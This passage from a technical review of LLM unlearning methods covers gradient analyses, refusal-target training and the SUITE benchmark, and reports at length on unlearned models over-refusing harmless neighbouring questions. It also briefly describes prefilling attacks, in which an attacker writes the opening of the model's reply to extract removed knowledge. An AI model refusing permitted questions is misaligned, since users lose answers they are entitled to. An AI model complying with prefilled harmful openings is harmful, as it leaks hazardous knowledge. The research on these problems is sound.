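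Singh and colleagues measured the gradients during unlearning and found the predicted pattern. With the Jensen-Shannon loss, the forget and retain gradients stayed close in size, and the win rate against the original model was stable. With the Kullback-Leibler loss, the forget gradient was large and the retain gradient small in the early steps, and the win rate dropped and did not recover with further training.

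The final win rates on the five historical events were 0.48 for JensUn and 0.36 for the Kullback-Leibler version, where 0.5 means as good as the original model. NPO scored 0.27, gradient difference 0.22 and gradient ascent 0. JensUn also kept more related knowledge, scoring 56.0 percent on the retain questions, compared with 51.3 for the Kullback-Leibler version and 60.1 for the original model. Both methods removed the target facts almost completely, so weaker forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

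The lemma explains only part of this result. It describes gradients on token scores, but how far a model moves also depends on the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which largely cancels the overall scale of a gradient. The first step could therefore be about as large under either loss, and JensUn's advantage would then have to come from the balance between forget and retain gradients in later steps. The lemma also doesn't distinguish neighbour questions from distant ones. Much of the Kullback-Leibler model's poor win rate came from repeating single tokens, which is general damage rather than the spread of refusals that Yuan and colleagues describe.

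### Measuring the conflict between gradients

Whether a training step damages retained answers depends on direction as well as size. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measure this with what they call the G-effect:

G-effect = (gradient of the loss on a set of answers) · (gradient of the unlearning objective)

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and a small unlearning step also improves those answers. When the dot product is negative, the step makes them worse. Ideally, the G-effect would be strongly negative on the forget set and zero or positive on everything else.

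This ideal is geometrically possible, because unless the gradients for forgotten and retained answers point in exactly the same direction, some small step will worsen the forgotten answers without worsening the retained ones. But none of the unlearning objectives that Wang and colleagues studied produced such steps consistently. They unlearned ten TOFU authors from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Under gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and the G-effect on retained answers followed a similar path.

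NPO did less harm partly because its weights shrink over time, and partly because at any one moment it tends to give more weight to examples whose removal barely affects retained answers. But those examples also contribute less to forgetting, and NPO gives large weights to some examples whose removal harms retained answers. Its G-effect on retained answers stayed negative overall, so small losses accumulated from step to step.

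Adding a retain loss helped but did not remove the conflict. Even with it, NPO reduced extraction strength from 0.77 to 0.08 on the forgotten authors and from 0.83 to 0.17 on the retained ones. Wang and colleagues then tried a gradient ascent that weights each token by a power of its current probability, so the updates shrink as a token becomes less likely. This lowered extraction strength further on the forgotten authors, to 0.005, and preserved much more of it on the retained ones, at 0.47.

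For the G-effect, Wang and colleagues assume that a matrix that depends on the model's curvature (how quickly its gradients change as the weights move) has singular values of similar size. They acknowledge that this assumption may hide important properties of the model. They also measure harm by the loss on the correct answer, which changes only slightly in the 20-token example above. A small negative G-effect is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't started refusing.

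### Entangled forget and retain data

All these arguments depend on some overlap between what the model should forget and what it should keep. Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for its effect under gradient difference. For a single forgotten example, the change in the answer to a retained question, compared with a retrained model, is

(ρ/n) × c × e / (1 − (ρ/n) × s)

Here ρ is the weight on the forget loss, n is the number of training examples and e is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example. The cross-leverage c measures how much a change aimed at the forgotten example also affects the retained one. The self-leverage s measures how distinctive the forgotten example is, given the retained data.

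If c is zero, the retained answer doesn't change however strong the unlearning is. Otherwise the side effect grows faster than the unlearning strength ρ, because raising ρ also shrinks the denominator. Raising ρ so that (ρ/n) × s goes from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the weight of the forget loss by 9 and the side effect by 81. When (ρ/n) × s reaches 1, the formula fails because the training objective no longer has a unique minimum.

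The formula is exact only for linear regression trained to its minimum. For neural networks it is an approximation that holds near the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version on TOFU with a one-billion-weight Llama model, to see whether leverage computed before unlearning could predict which retained examples would change most. The rank correlations were between 0.26 and 0.49, where 1 is a perfect ranking. These are well above chance, but simpler measures such as each example's loss did about as well, and leverage did not predict how large the changes would be.

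Mavrothalassitis and colleagues describe cases where gradient difference moves the model the wrong way from the first step, even though the formula suggests that side effects vanish when unlearning is gentle enough. In the simplest case, the model has a single weight and the examples to forget are just like the retained ones. Removing them leaves the average example unchanged, so a model retrained without them is identical to the original. Gradient difference instead subtracts the forget loss from an equal retain loss, which leaves only the penalty on large weights, and this penalty pulls the weight to zero. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the weight should stay at 1.75.

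The cancellation is complete only because the objective weights the two average losses equally. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that the problem persists for less similar data, over a range of correlations and forget-set sizes. But they count any departure from the retrained model as a failure, and a developer removing weapons knowledge may have good reason to go further than retraining would.

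Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also give a more general argument for forget sets chosen at random. A model retrained without the forgotten examples should do about as well on them as on new test examples, because it has seen neither. The probability that its accuracy on the two differs by at least ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²) for m forgotten examples. With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.4 percent. They conclude that forcing down accuracy on a random forget set must also harm the model's general performance.

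The proof does not fully support that conclusion, because the bound applies to a model whose training did not involve the forgotten examples, and unlearning trains on them directly. The bound doesn't rule out a model that fails on exactly those examples and works everywhere else. Developers also rarely choose forget sets at random, since they usually want to remove material about a particular person, book or topic.

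Unlearning can work well in theory when the forget and retain data barely overlap. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies linear models and small neural networks whose training examples share almost no features. It proves that a single gradient ascent step comes close to retraining if the step size is carefully chosen, and that in one setting this does not harm performance on new data. The result does not cover neighbour questions, which by definition overlap with the forget data.

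Even heavy overlap doesn't make damage inevitable. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to sort pictures into 20 broad groups, then made it forget that aquarium fish belong to the group "fish". DELETE, an existing method, reduced test accuracy on the other kinds of fish from 80 to 3 percent, but accuracy on unrelated pictures fell only from 85 to 82 percent. An average over all retained pictures would have hidden most of the damage.

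Cheng and colleagues avoided nearly all of the accuracy loss on other fish by unlearning aquarium fish in two stages. They first raised the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on unrelated pictures steady. They then retrained on the other fish, removing from each step any component that would change either of those two losses. Final accuracy was 78 percent on the other fish and 2 percent on aquarium fish. They prove that sufficiently small steps keep lowering the loss on the other fish while leaving the other two losses almost unchanged. The proof assumes smooth losses, and it fails if the gradient for the other fish is a linear combination of the other two gradients.

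Holding the average forget loss steady was not enough. Some aquarium fish became easy to classify again while others became harder, and the average hid this, just as it hides the lost first token in the 20-token answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore also had to keep the spread of losses close to what it was after the first stage. The method requires developers to know in advance which examples are neighbours. The conflict is also probably sharper between fish that all carry the same label than between two people who each have their own biography.

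### Unlearning without retain data

Developers sometimes have no retain data, or only a stand-in such as general Wikipedia text. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that a trained model and a forget set don't always contain enough information to work out what retraining would produce.

A program can learn a cut-off by storing the smallest number labelled "yes". If 3 and 5 are labelled "yes" in one training set, and 3 and 9 in another, the cut-off is 3 for both. Retraining after deleting 3 would give a cut-off of 5 for the first set and 9 for the second. An unlearning procedure given only the cut-off and the number to delete receives the same input in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

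A model can avoid this problem by storing more about its training data than its ordinary task requires. Radić and colleagues show that, without support for deletion, a cut-off learned from 1,000 examples, with a million possible positions, can carry as little as 10 bits of information about the data. Supporting the deletion of up to m examples takes on the order of m times as much.

The result is relevant to gradient ascent and NPO when developers use them without a retain loss, but it doesn't predict that the resulting models will refuse too often. Because the procedure must rely on a guess, it could remove too little as easily as too much. Radić and colleagues define success as closely matching retraining for every possible dataset and deletion request, so a method can fail their test and still handle most requests well. They also require that a model come out nearly unchanged when nobody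 requests a deletion, which excludes the trivial solution of always returning the same model. Their examples are simple learners such as cut-offs and linear classifiers. Large language models memorise much more of their training data, and it is still an open question whether an unlearning method could make use of that.

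## Experiments that train a model to say it does not know

Yuan and colleagues found that refusals spread to similar questions, as their argument predicts. They compared nine combinations of forget loss and retain loss, one of which uses their answer-preservation loss. The tests covered invented authors, a series of deletion requests and real people.

### Invented authors

Yuan and colleagues started from a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights that had learned about all 200 TOFU authors. They trained it to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 percent) in five passes over the forget set, at the same learning rate each time. The table gives the results of "I don't know" training with an ordinary retain loss. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is a full match.

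| Authors to forget | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

After forgetting two authors, the model failed on questions about many of the invented authors it was supposed to keep, but it could still answer questions about real authors and world facts. After forgetting ten, it refused almost everything, even a question about where to find the Eiffel Tower. The model that had forgotten 20 authors was asked for a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica, whom it should have remembered. It replied, "That's a mystery to me as well."

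The rows differ in training length as well as in the size of the forget set. Yuan and colleagues trained on batches of 32 examples, so five passes took about 6 steps for two authors, 31 for ten and 62 for twenty. The slight recovery at twenty authors may come from the longer training, which also includes more retained examples, but they don't discuss it.

They repeated the experiment with LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Model utility stayed at 0.75 after the model was trained to forget ten authors, but the model had barely learned to refuse. Its forgetting score, which is one minus the average of five measures on the forget set, was 0.26, compared with 0.80 under full training. With 20 authors, the forgetting score rose to 0.71 and utility fell to 0.43.

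### Real people

For a more realistic test, Yuan and colleagues chose 20 people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct has memorised well, such as the film director Dario Argento. They asked it 20 questions about each and used its answers as the forget set. They used 20 other people for the retain set and a further 20, whom no method trained on, for the neighbour questions in the test.

In the table, neighbour utility is the harmonic mean of six measures on those questions. TriviaQA consists of short factual questions, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. Every method uses an ordinary retain loss except the one in the answer preservation row.

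| Method | Neighbour utility | Forgetting | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.638 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| "I don't know" training with answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.620 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Preference training towards refusals | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.622 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Gradient difference | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.588 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
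| NPO | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.535 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.625 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Training the model to say "I don't know" reduced neighbour utility from 0.61 to 0.00 but lowered its MMLU score by little more than a point. Yuan and colleagues tried several learning rates and training lengths for the existing methods and reported the best outcome, so a careless choice of settings doesn't explain the result.

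The neighbour scores show almost pure over-refusal. Word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.78 to 0.002, while the average probability of those answers rose slightly, from 0.338 to 0.355. The earlier 20-token example shows the same pattern.

The TriviaQA score fell by half, from 0.51 to 0.25. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it fell because TriviaQA's short questions and answers resemble the forget set. That is plausible, but how the model has to answer probably matters too. TriviaQA, unlike MMLU, requires a written answer, so refusals lower the score. GSM8K also requires written answers, but its score held at 0.75, so this requirement alone isn't enough to trigger refusals. TriviaQA also resembles the forget set in subject, since both ask for facts about the world, and the experiment can't separate the effect of subject from that of format.

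With LoRA, "I don't know" training still reduced neighbour utility to 0.00, with a forgetting score of 0.80, but TriviaQA fell only to 0.46. The questions had the same format as before, so resemblance between the questions can't fully explain how far refusals spread.

### The answer-preservation loss

The answer-preservation loss adds what an ordinary retain loss lacks, a direct push against refusals. For each retained question, let a be the probability of the whole correct answer and r the probability of a refusal drawn from the list of 100 wordings. The loss is

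L = −(1/β) log σ(−β log(r/a))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a setting, which they fixed at 0.1. To simplify this, write M for log(r/a). Then σ(−βM) is 1/(1 + e^(βM)), and e^(βM) is (r/a)^β, so

L = (1/β) log(1 + (r/a)^β)

The loss is close to zero when the answer is far more likely than the refusal, and it grows as the refusal catches up. Differentiating with respect to M gives

W = e^(βM) / (1 + e^(βM)) = 1 / (1 + (a/r)^β)

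Since M is log r − log a, the gradient with respect to the model's weights is

gradient of L = W × (gradient of log r − gradient of log a)

Each training step moves the model's parameters against the gradient, which makes the refusal less likely and the answer more likely. The factor W scales the size of the step.

In the 20-token example, each answer token had a probability of 0.98 before unlearning, so the whole answer had a probability of 0.67. If the refusal's initial probability was one in ten billion, W was 0.09. After unlearning, the first answer token's probability had fallen to 0.40, which lowered the whole answer's probability to 0.27, while the first token of the refusal had a probability of 0.55. If the rest of the refusal was certain to follow, W rose to 0.52. The pressure is more than five times as strong once the model has started to refuse. The small β also keeps some pressure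 on from the beginning, since with β = 1 the initial W would have been practically zero.

On TOFU, this loss kept model utility between 0.75 and 0.76 for all three forget sets, compared with 0.67, 0.00 and 0.06 under the ordinary retain loss. The forgetting scores were nearly as high as with the ordinary loss, between 0.74 and 0.76. Utility was stable, but there was still some damage. The share of replies about retained authors that followed from the correct answer fell from 92 percent with two authors to forget to 63 percent with twenty. This measure also penalises added details, so not all of the replies that failed it were refusals or mistakes.

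On real people, answer preservation raised neighbour utility from 0.00 to 0.53 at the same forgetting score, 0.82. Because the forget loss was the same in both runs, this is the best evidence that the ordinary retain loss failed to limit refusals. The repair was incomplete, however. Only 44 percent of neighbour replies contained the correct answer, compared with 63 percent for the original model. The TriviaQA score recovered only from 0.25 to 0.34. The score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, was 0.27, lower than both the original model's 0.36 and the 0.32 reached with the ordinary retain loss.

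Some of the remaining loss may not be caused by forgetting. In the LoRA experiments, ordinary training on the retain set alone gave a neighbour utility of 0.48. "I don't know" training with answer preservation gave a slightly higher neighbour utility of 0.53. It scored 0.47 on TriviaQA.

The loss also worked with preference training, but it weakened forgetting more. On the task of forgetting ten TOFU authors, it raised utility from 0.00 to 0.72 but lowered the forgetting score from 0.82 to 0.55.

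### Methods that teach no refusal

The suppression methods in the real-people table also damaged neighbour answers, but differently. After NPO, the replies still contained 54 percent of the words in the correct neighbour answers, but only 13 percent of the replies contained the correct fact. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to give relevant but wrong answers. On TOFU, the NPO model that had forgotten 20 authors answered the question about Kingston by denying that the city had any renowned romance authors.

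Gradient difference had a neighbour utility of 0.24, close to NPO's 0.21, but this score overstates the harm to neighbours. Its replies contained the correct fact 48 percent of the time, slightly more often than those of the answer-preservation model. The utility, a harmonic mean, is low mainly because the average probability of the correct answers fell to 0.06. If that probability had stayed at its original level, neighbour utility would have been about 0.56. The serious damage was further from the topic, where the arithmetic score fell from 0.76 to 0.27 and the TriviaQA score from 0.51 to 0.07.

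Yuan and colleagues propose maximum entropy as an alternative form of suppression. The idea is to make the model as uncertain about forget-set text as a model with random weights, which has no knowledge to leak. For each token, training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions P and a uniform distribution over all K tokens in its vocabulary:

Σ P(j) log(P(j) / (1/K)) = Σ P(j) log P(j) + log K = log K − H(P)

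H(P) is the entropy of the predictions, which is highest when every token is equally likely. Reducing the loss therefore raises the entropy. The loss can't fall below zero, so this method has a natural stopping point that gradient ascent lacks. Yuan and colleagues apply it to the questions as well as the answers, because performance on retained authors was less stable when they left the questions out.

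With an ordinary retain loss, maximum entropy had a neighbour utility of 0.49 and a forgetting score of 0.93. Its TriviaQA score stayed at 0.49, and it was the only method under full training that largely preserved that score. On TOFU, utility stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. However, the model answers forget questions with strings of unrelated characters. Developers who want to remove knowledge without causing over-refusal might accept this, but a user who asks about a forgotten person gets a nonsensical reply with no explanation.

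### Repeated deletion requests

Privacy requests arrive over time, so a developer may have to unlearn from the same model repeatedly. Yuan and colleagues simulated this on TOFU with three series of requests: ten to forget 2 authors each, ten to forget 10 each, and nine to forget 20 each. After each request, the retain set contained the authors not yet forgotten. By the end of the last series, the model had forgotten 90 percent of TOFU's authors.

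Even when each request covered only two authors, every existing method except "I don't know" training with an ordinary retain loss reduced utility almost to zero at some point. NPO failed within a few requests, although it had worked for forgetting 20 authors at once. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the reference model, against which NPO measures how far an answer's probability has dropped. For each new request, the reference was the model left by the previous request. When they kept the first model as the reference throughout, utility stabilised. A developer who did this would have to store a model that still contained the data people had asked to delete.

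Maximum entropy remained effective in all three series. Answer preservation worked well at first, but its utility declined over the last few of the larger requests and was close to zero once 90 percent of the authors had been unlearned. The drop came from questions about real authors and world facts. Word overlap and factual accuracy stayed stable on the retain set, which covers the authors still used in training.

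Yuan and colleagues suspect that the adaptive weight, W, causes the late decline. With few retained examples left, the model can easily make every correct answer far more likely than a refusal. W then becomes small and the loss has little effect, although refusals may still be spreading to questions outside the retain set. To test a remedy, the researchers added random examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, so that the retain set never fell below 2,000 examples. This largely prevented the decline.

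The benefit of adding Alpaca examples doesn't confirm the explanation involving W, however, because the examples made the retain set both larger and broader in subject matter. The model may have kept its general knowledge because the retain set covered more of it, whatever happened to W. Either way, a retain set of close neighbours can leave more distant questions unprotected.

### Later tests of refusal training

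Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, used the same three settings and reported the same contrast. On real people, neighbour utility was 0.00 after "I don't know" training with an ordinary retain loss and 0.53 with answer preservation. The replication is only partly independent, because their scores for these methods on MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks match Yuan and colleagues' to the last digit, so they probably reused the earlier models or results.

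Zare Zade and colleagues' own method makes a model recall facts less precisely, without teaching it to refuse. A language model predicts each token by giving different amounts of attention to the tokens before it. The researchers make a frozen copy of the model and divide its attention scores by a number greater than one, which spreads the attention more evenly. In the copy, the words that carry facts become much less likely, while grammatical words such as "is" and "the" are less affected. They then train the original model to match the copy on the forget set. On real people, the method scored 0.56 for neighbour utility, slightly above answer preservation, but only 0.69 for arithmetic, compared with 0.73 for answer preservation.

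Maximum entropy did worse in Zare Zade and colleagues' experiments, with a forgetting score of only 0.48 on real people, compared with 0.93 in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The main reason is probably that Zare Zade and colleagues count repetitive replies to forget questions as a failure, whereas Yuan and colleagues ignore repetition on the forget set.

Gu and colleagues reported a much worse side effect for a method they call "I don't know" training with answer preservation. After they used it to unlearn hazardous biology from Zephyr, MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.5 percent and correct answers about world knowledge from 1,591 to 1,502. But instruction-following, which they measured on a set of commonsense questions, fell from 99 to 26.6 percent. In their training details, they describe ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on refusals and don't mention the answer-preservation term, so the result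 may not apply to training that includes it. The question format may also have contributed, because they generated multiple-choice questions for the refusal training and the commonsense test is also multiple choice.

Training towards a refusal doesn't always have such large effects. With Singh and colleagues' JensUn, which Peleg and colleagues later extended as JensUn++, only 4.2 percent of the model's replies to neighbour questions were refusals or garbled text. Training towards "Don't know that" instead of "No idea" also removed the target facts completely. However, the model had been trained on the neighbour questions in that test, whereas Yuan and colleagues asked about people their model had not seen in training. The two results are therefore compatible, and the difference may be due as much to the retain data as to the loss.

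Other researchers have tried to teach the model which questions to refuse and which to answer. *RULE* (2025) first trains a model to refuse and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and earns rewards for refusing forget questions and answering permitted ones. *ASRU* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that handle both images and text. Its first stage produced a model that refused needlessly on the retain set, so the second stage rewards informative answers to retained examples that closely resemble the forget set.

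### Over-refusal as a training target

In *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026) explicitly train a model to avoid over-refusal. Their method also aims to remove the target knowledge, preserve general abilities and resist prefilling attacks. In these attacks, an attacker writes the start of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here are the detailed instructions", and lets the model continue.

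The researchers first convert all the training material into questions and answers. Unlearning data often mixes book chapters or technical passages with short questions. With this mix, they found that the gradients for the different goals were almost unrelated in a three-billion-weight Llama model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.08. After the conversion, it became strongly positive. The training data also pairs each forbidden topic with closely related harmless topics generated by another language model, for example building cyberweapons with general principles of computer security.

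The training itself uses a teacher and a student. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that receives a written instruction for each goal, such as refusing questions about one topic and answering questions about its neighbours. The student sees only the question and learns to give the same token scores as the teacher. With s for the student's scores and t for the teacher's, the loss is

Σ d(sᵢ, tᵢ) over the teacher's top K tokens + α × Σ d(sⱼ, tⱼ) over the student's top K tokens

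where d measures the distance between two scores and α sets the weight of the second sum. The first sum teaches the student what the teacher would say. The second corrects tokens that the student favours but the teacher doesn't. On a neighbour question, that should include the opening of an unwanted refusal.

Zhong and colleagues test for over-refusal with multiple-choice questions about neighbouring topics, and include a refusal such as "I do not know" among the options. A model can therefore lose marks by refusing, which it can't do on MMLU. But they report accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer. A model that picks the right option might also still refuse in conversation.

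They applied the method to the Harry Potter books and to hazardous knowledge of computer security. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals to forbidden questions and correct answers to other questions, and with *DUET* (2026), an earlier teacher-student method that uses only the teacher's top tokens. Target knowledge scores measure word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100. All other scores are percentages.

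| Method | Potter: neighbour accuracy | Potter: target knowledge | Potter: attack success | Security: neighbour accuracy | Security: target knowledge | Security: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.3 | 32.1 | 70.5 | 96.3 | 68.5 | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuning with refusals | 50.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 95.3 | 34.2 | 44.7 |
| *DUET* | 26.8 | 3.2 | 39.5 | 95.3 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 58.5 | 2.7 | 12.5 | 88.8 | 8.1 | 5.1 |

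The new method removed most of the target knowledge about Harry Potter without lowering neighbour accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning with refusals lowered neighbour accuracy by 6.6 points and reduced MMLU from 60.8 to 50.2, while the new method left MMLU at 59.2.

The security results are less favourable to the new method, which lowered neighbour accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with one point for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues write that fine-tuning collapsed on the retention measures in this test, but their figures show that it kept nearly all of its neighbour accuracy and general knowledge. Its weakness was leaving half of the target knowledge in place. The new method removed far more, so the comparison doesn't show which would do less harm if both removed the same amount.

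Zhong and colleagues also add the changes on all five measures into an overall score, and their method scores well ahead on both topics. Over-refusal has little effect on this score. On Harry Potter, resistance to prefilling attacks contributes 58 of the method's 80.8 points and neighbour accuracy contributes 1.2.

Almost all of the improvement over *DUET* on neighbour questions came from the new training data and the teacher's separate instructions, and very little came from the new loss. *DUET*'s teacher received the instructions for all the goals at once and scored only 26.8 percent on the Harry Potter neighbours, and the student that learned from it scored the same. When Zhong and colleagues kept their new data and separate instructions but put back *DUET*'s one-way loss, neighbour accuracy was 57.6 percent, less than a point below their full method.

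## Tests on real facts at increasing distance from the forgotten topic

Most of the studies above compare harmless questions near the forgotten topic, such as those about other famous people, with questions far from it, such as school arithmetic. Peleg and colleagues built a benchmark with many steps in between, called SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), to measure how the damage changes with distance. It covers four topics that ordinary models already know something about: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness, and Britney Spears's 13-year legal guardianship.

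### The design of SUITE

The forget set for the Challenger disaster has 25 facts, including that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Direct questions name the shuttle and ask for the fact. Reverse questions give the fact and ask which shuttle it was. Indirect questions, which appear only in the test, leave out the name, for example by asking how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened. Each question comes in 15 versions. One language model wrote the training versions and another wrote the test versions. SUITE counts a fact as forgotten only if none of the test versions gets the model to reveal it.

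The harmless questions cover 16 tiers of related subjects, numbered 0 to 15. Three more groups test whether a model reacts to the form of a question, whether it reacts to a single word in it, and whether it retains its general knowledge.

| Group | Subject or example |
|---|---|
| Tier 0 | The shuttle Challenger, apart from the disaster |
| Tier 1 | The loss of the shuttle Columbia |
| Tier 5 | Voyager 2's flight past Uranus |
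| Tier 10 | The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge |
| Tier 15 | The International Space Station |
| Same form | How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish? |
| Same word | How deep is the Challenger Deep? |
| General knowledge | In what year did Julius Caesar's assassins kill him? |

The training data include other questions from tiers 0 to 10, but nothing from tiers 11 to 15. Each tier has 25 test questions, so one answer changes the tier's score by four percentage points.

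The order of the tiers is partly subjective. Gemini 3 Pro proposed it and the researchers checked it by hand, but it places the Chernobyl accident (tier 3) closer to the Challenger disaster than the Apollo 13 mission (tier 4), and an oil spill (tier 11) closer than the Apollo 11 moon landing (tier 14). Small differences in tier are therefore not very reliable, though tier 0, which covers the same spacecraft, is clearly the closest.

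### Training on narrower data

The dataset of historical events that Singh and colleagues used for JensUn has no equivalent of tier 0. Its retain questions for the Challenger disaster are about Apollo 11, the Soviet Luna and Venera probes, and other missions. To test the effect of this gap, Peleg and colleagues made a training set in the same style, in which all the forget questions were direct and the retain questions came only from tiers 1 to 5. They used it to make a Llama model with three billion weights unlearn the disaster.

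The table gives the results on SUITE's test questions, in percent. PDU is a suppression method that treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Facts still revealed | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | Same form | Same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 44 | 36 | 48 | 36 | 70 |
| Gradient difference | 16 | 0 | 14 | 19 | 6 | 42 |
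| NPO | 96 | 16 | 21 | 38 | 26 | 58 |
| PDU | 92 | 12 | 24 | 34 | 20 | 64 |
| RMU | 100 | 0 | 38 | 45 | 34 | 56 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 36 | 43 | 24 | 64 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 32 | 43 | 36 | 70 |

Every method lost most or all of tier 0. Further out, the results depend on the retain loss. Gradient difference, NPO and PDU train the model on the retained answers, and they did worse at every distance. RMU, JensUn and JensUn++ hold the model close to its original behaviour on the retain set, and their scores stayed within five points of the original model's in every tier beyond 0. With these three methods, the damage drops sharply from almost total for the shuttle itself to slight for the next closest subject.

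RMU's row is the strangest because the model lost every answer about the shuttle's ordinary history, yet still revealed each of the 25 facts about the disaster in response to at least one version of the question. Peleg and colleagues found a likely reason when they looked at ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". The RMU model answered all ten with gibberish, but gave plausible (though often wrong) answers when they wrote "challenger" with a small c. It had apparently learned to respond to the capitalised word with gibberish. Most tier 0 questions would trigger this, but a reverse question would not because it doesn't name the shuttle.

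The letter puzzle from the beginning, about the first letter to appear twice in "Challenger", was one of these ten questions. Only JensUn++ gave the right answer, L. When the word was written with a lowercase c, gradient difference, PDU and JensUn answered L, while JensUn++ answered C. The puzzle illustrates well how a harmless word can trigger a failure, but it is a poor way to rank methods.

The narrow data also make a poor test. Following the older dataset's practice, Peleg and colleagues first scored the models on reworded versions of the retain questions used in training. The model unlearned with NPO scored 76.5 percent, compared with 27.7 for the original model. But on unseen questions about the same five subjects, its accuracy had fallen from 36 to 21 percent. The retain loss had taught the model the answers in its retain set but did not help it answer other questions about the same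 subjects.

### Training on SUITE's data

When Peleg and colleagues trained on SUITE's own data instead, gradient difference's retain score rose from 23.8 to 45.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the original model. The share of facts revealed fell from 16 to 4 percent. NPO's retain score barely changed, but its share of facts revealed fell from 96 to 12 percent. RMU's share stayed at 100 percent.

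The data alone do not account for gradient difference's improvement. Its learning rate was ten times lower on the SUITE data, and its retain loss had twice the weight relative to the forget loss, so the training was much gentler. JensUn is a somewhat cleaner comparison. Its retain score rose from 45.7 to 49.1 percent even though its learning rate was higher than before, but its retain loss also had twice the weight.

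It is less clear which part of the data helps. With JensUn++, leaving out the same-form questions lowered the retain score from 50.5 to 48.5 percent, or about 13 of the 650 test questions. Leaving out the same-word questions or the general knowledge made even less difference, and the model did slightly better on same-word questions when it had not trained on any. Peleg and colleagues did not try leaving out tier 0, which is the most likely source of the improvement. With JensUn++, the model answered none of the tier 0 questions after the narrow training and 36 percent after training on SUITE.

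### How JensUn++ works

JensUn++ is a refusal-target method. Like JensUn, it uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for both the forget and retain losses, but it changes the refusal, the token weights and how the two losses interact.

JensUn trains models to answer "No idea", but they often produced "NoNoNo" instead. For JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues based the target on a refusal that the model already used. They asked it questions that nobody could answer, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular morning in 1863, and added "Unfortunately," to the start of its usual reply. The Llama model's target became "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

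**First-token weighting.** A model that starts with the wrong token may never get to the rest of its answer. JensUn++ therefore gives the first token half of the total weight, in both losses. For an answer of n tokens,

w₁ = 1/2, and wₜ = 1 / (2(n − 1)) for each later token

In the earlier 20-token example, where a refusal took over the first token, this weighting would raise the ordinary training loss to 0.47 instead of 0.065. (JensUn++ uses a different loss, so its own numbers would not be the same, but the first token's share of the weight still goes from one twentieth to one half.)

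**Refusal after a partial answer.** A model that has only learned to open with a refusal may still give the old answer if its response starts another way. In half of the forget examples, JensUn++ therefore puts the first i tokens of the old answer before the refusal, to train the model to break off and refuse. The probability of each i is proportional to 1/i, so short openings are more common. For a four-token answer, the refusal follows one, two, three or all four tokens in about 24, 12, 8 and 6 percent of forget examples. At each of these positions, the loss also pushes the model towards "Unfortunately", which trains it to refuse sooner.

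This step matters a great deal for forgetting. Without it, the model still revealed 48 percent of the facts, even though the training loss fell below one millionth, which looks like perfect learning.

**Loss balancing.** To stop the forget gradient from dominating early in training, JensUn++ rescales the forget loss at each step:

total loss = λ_f × α × forget loss + λ_r × retain loss, with α = ‖g_r‖ / (‖g_f‖ + ε)

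Here g_f and g_r are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the token scores, ‖·‖ is the length of a gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the Llama model, λ_f was 0.33 and λ_r was 1, so the forget gradient was about a third as long as the retain gradient. At the first step the retain gradient is zero, and scaling by it would cancel the forgetting, so the rule applies only when both losses are above 0.00001.

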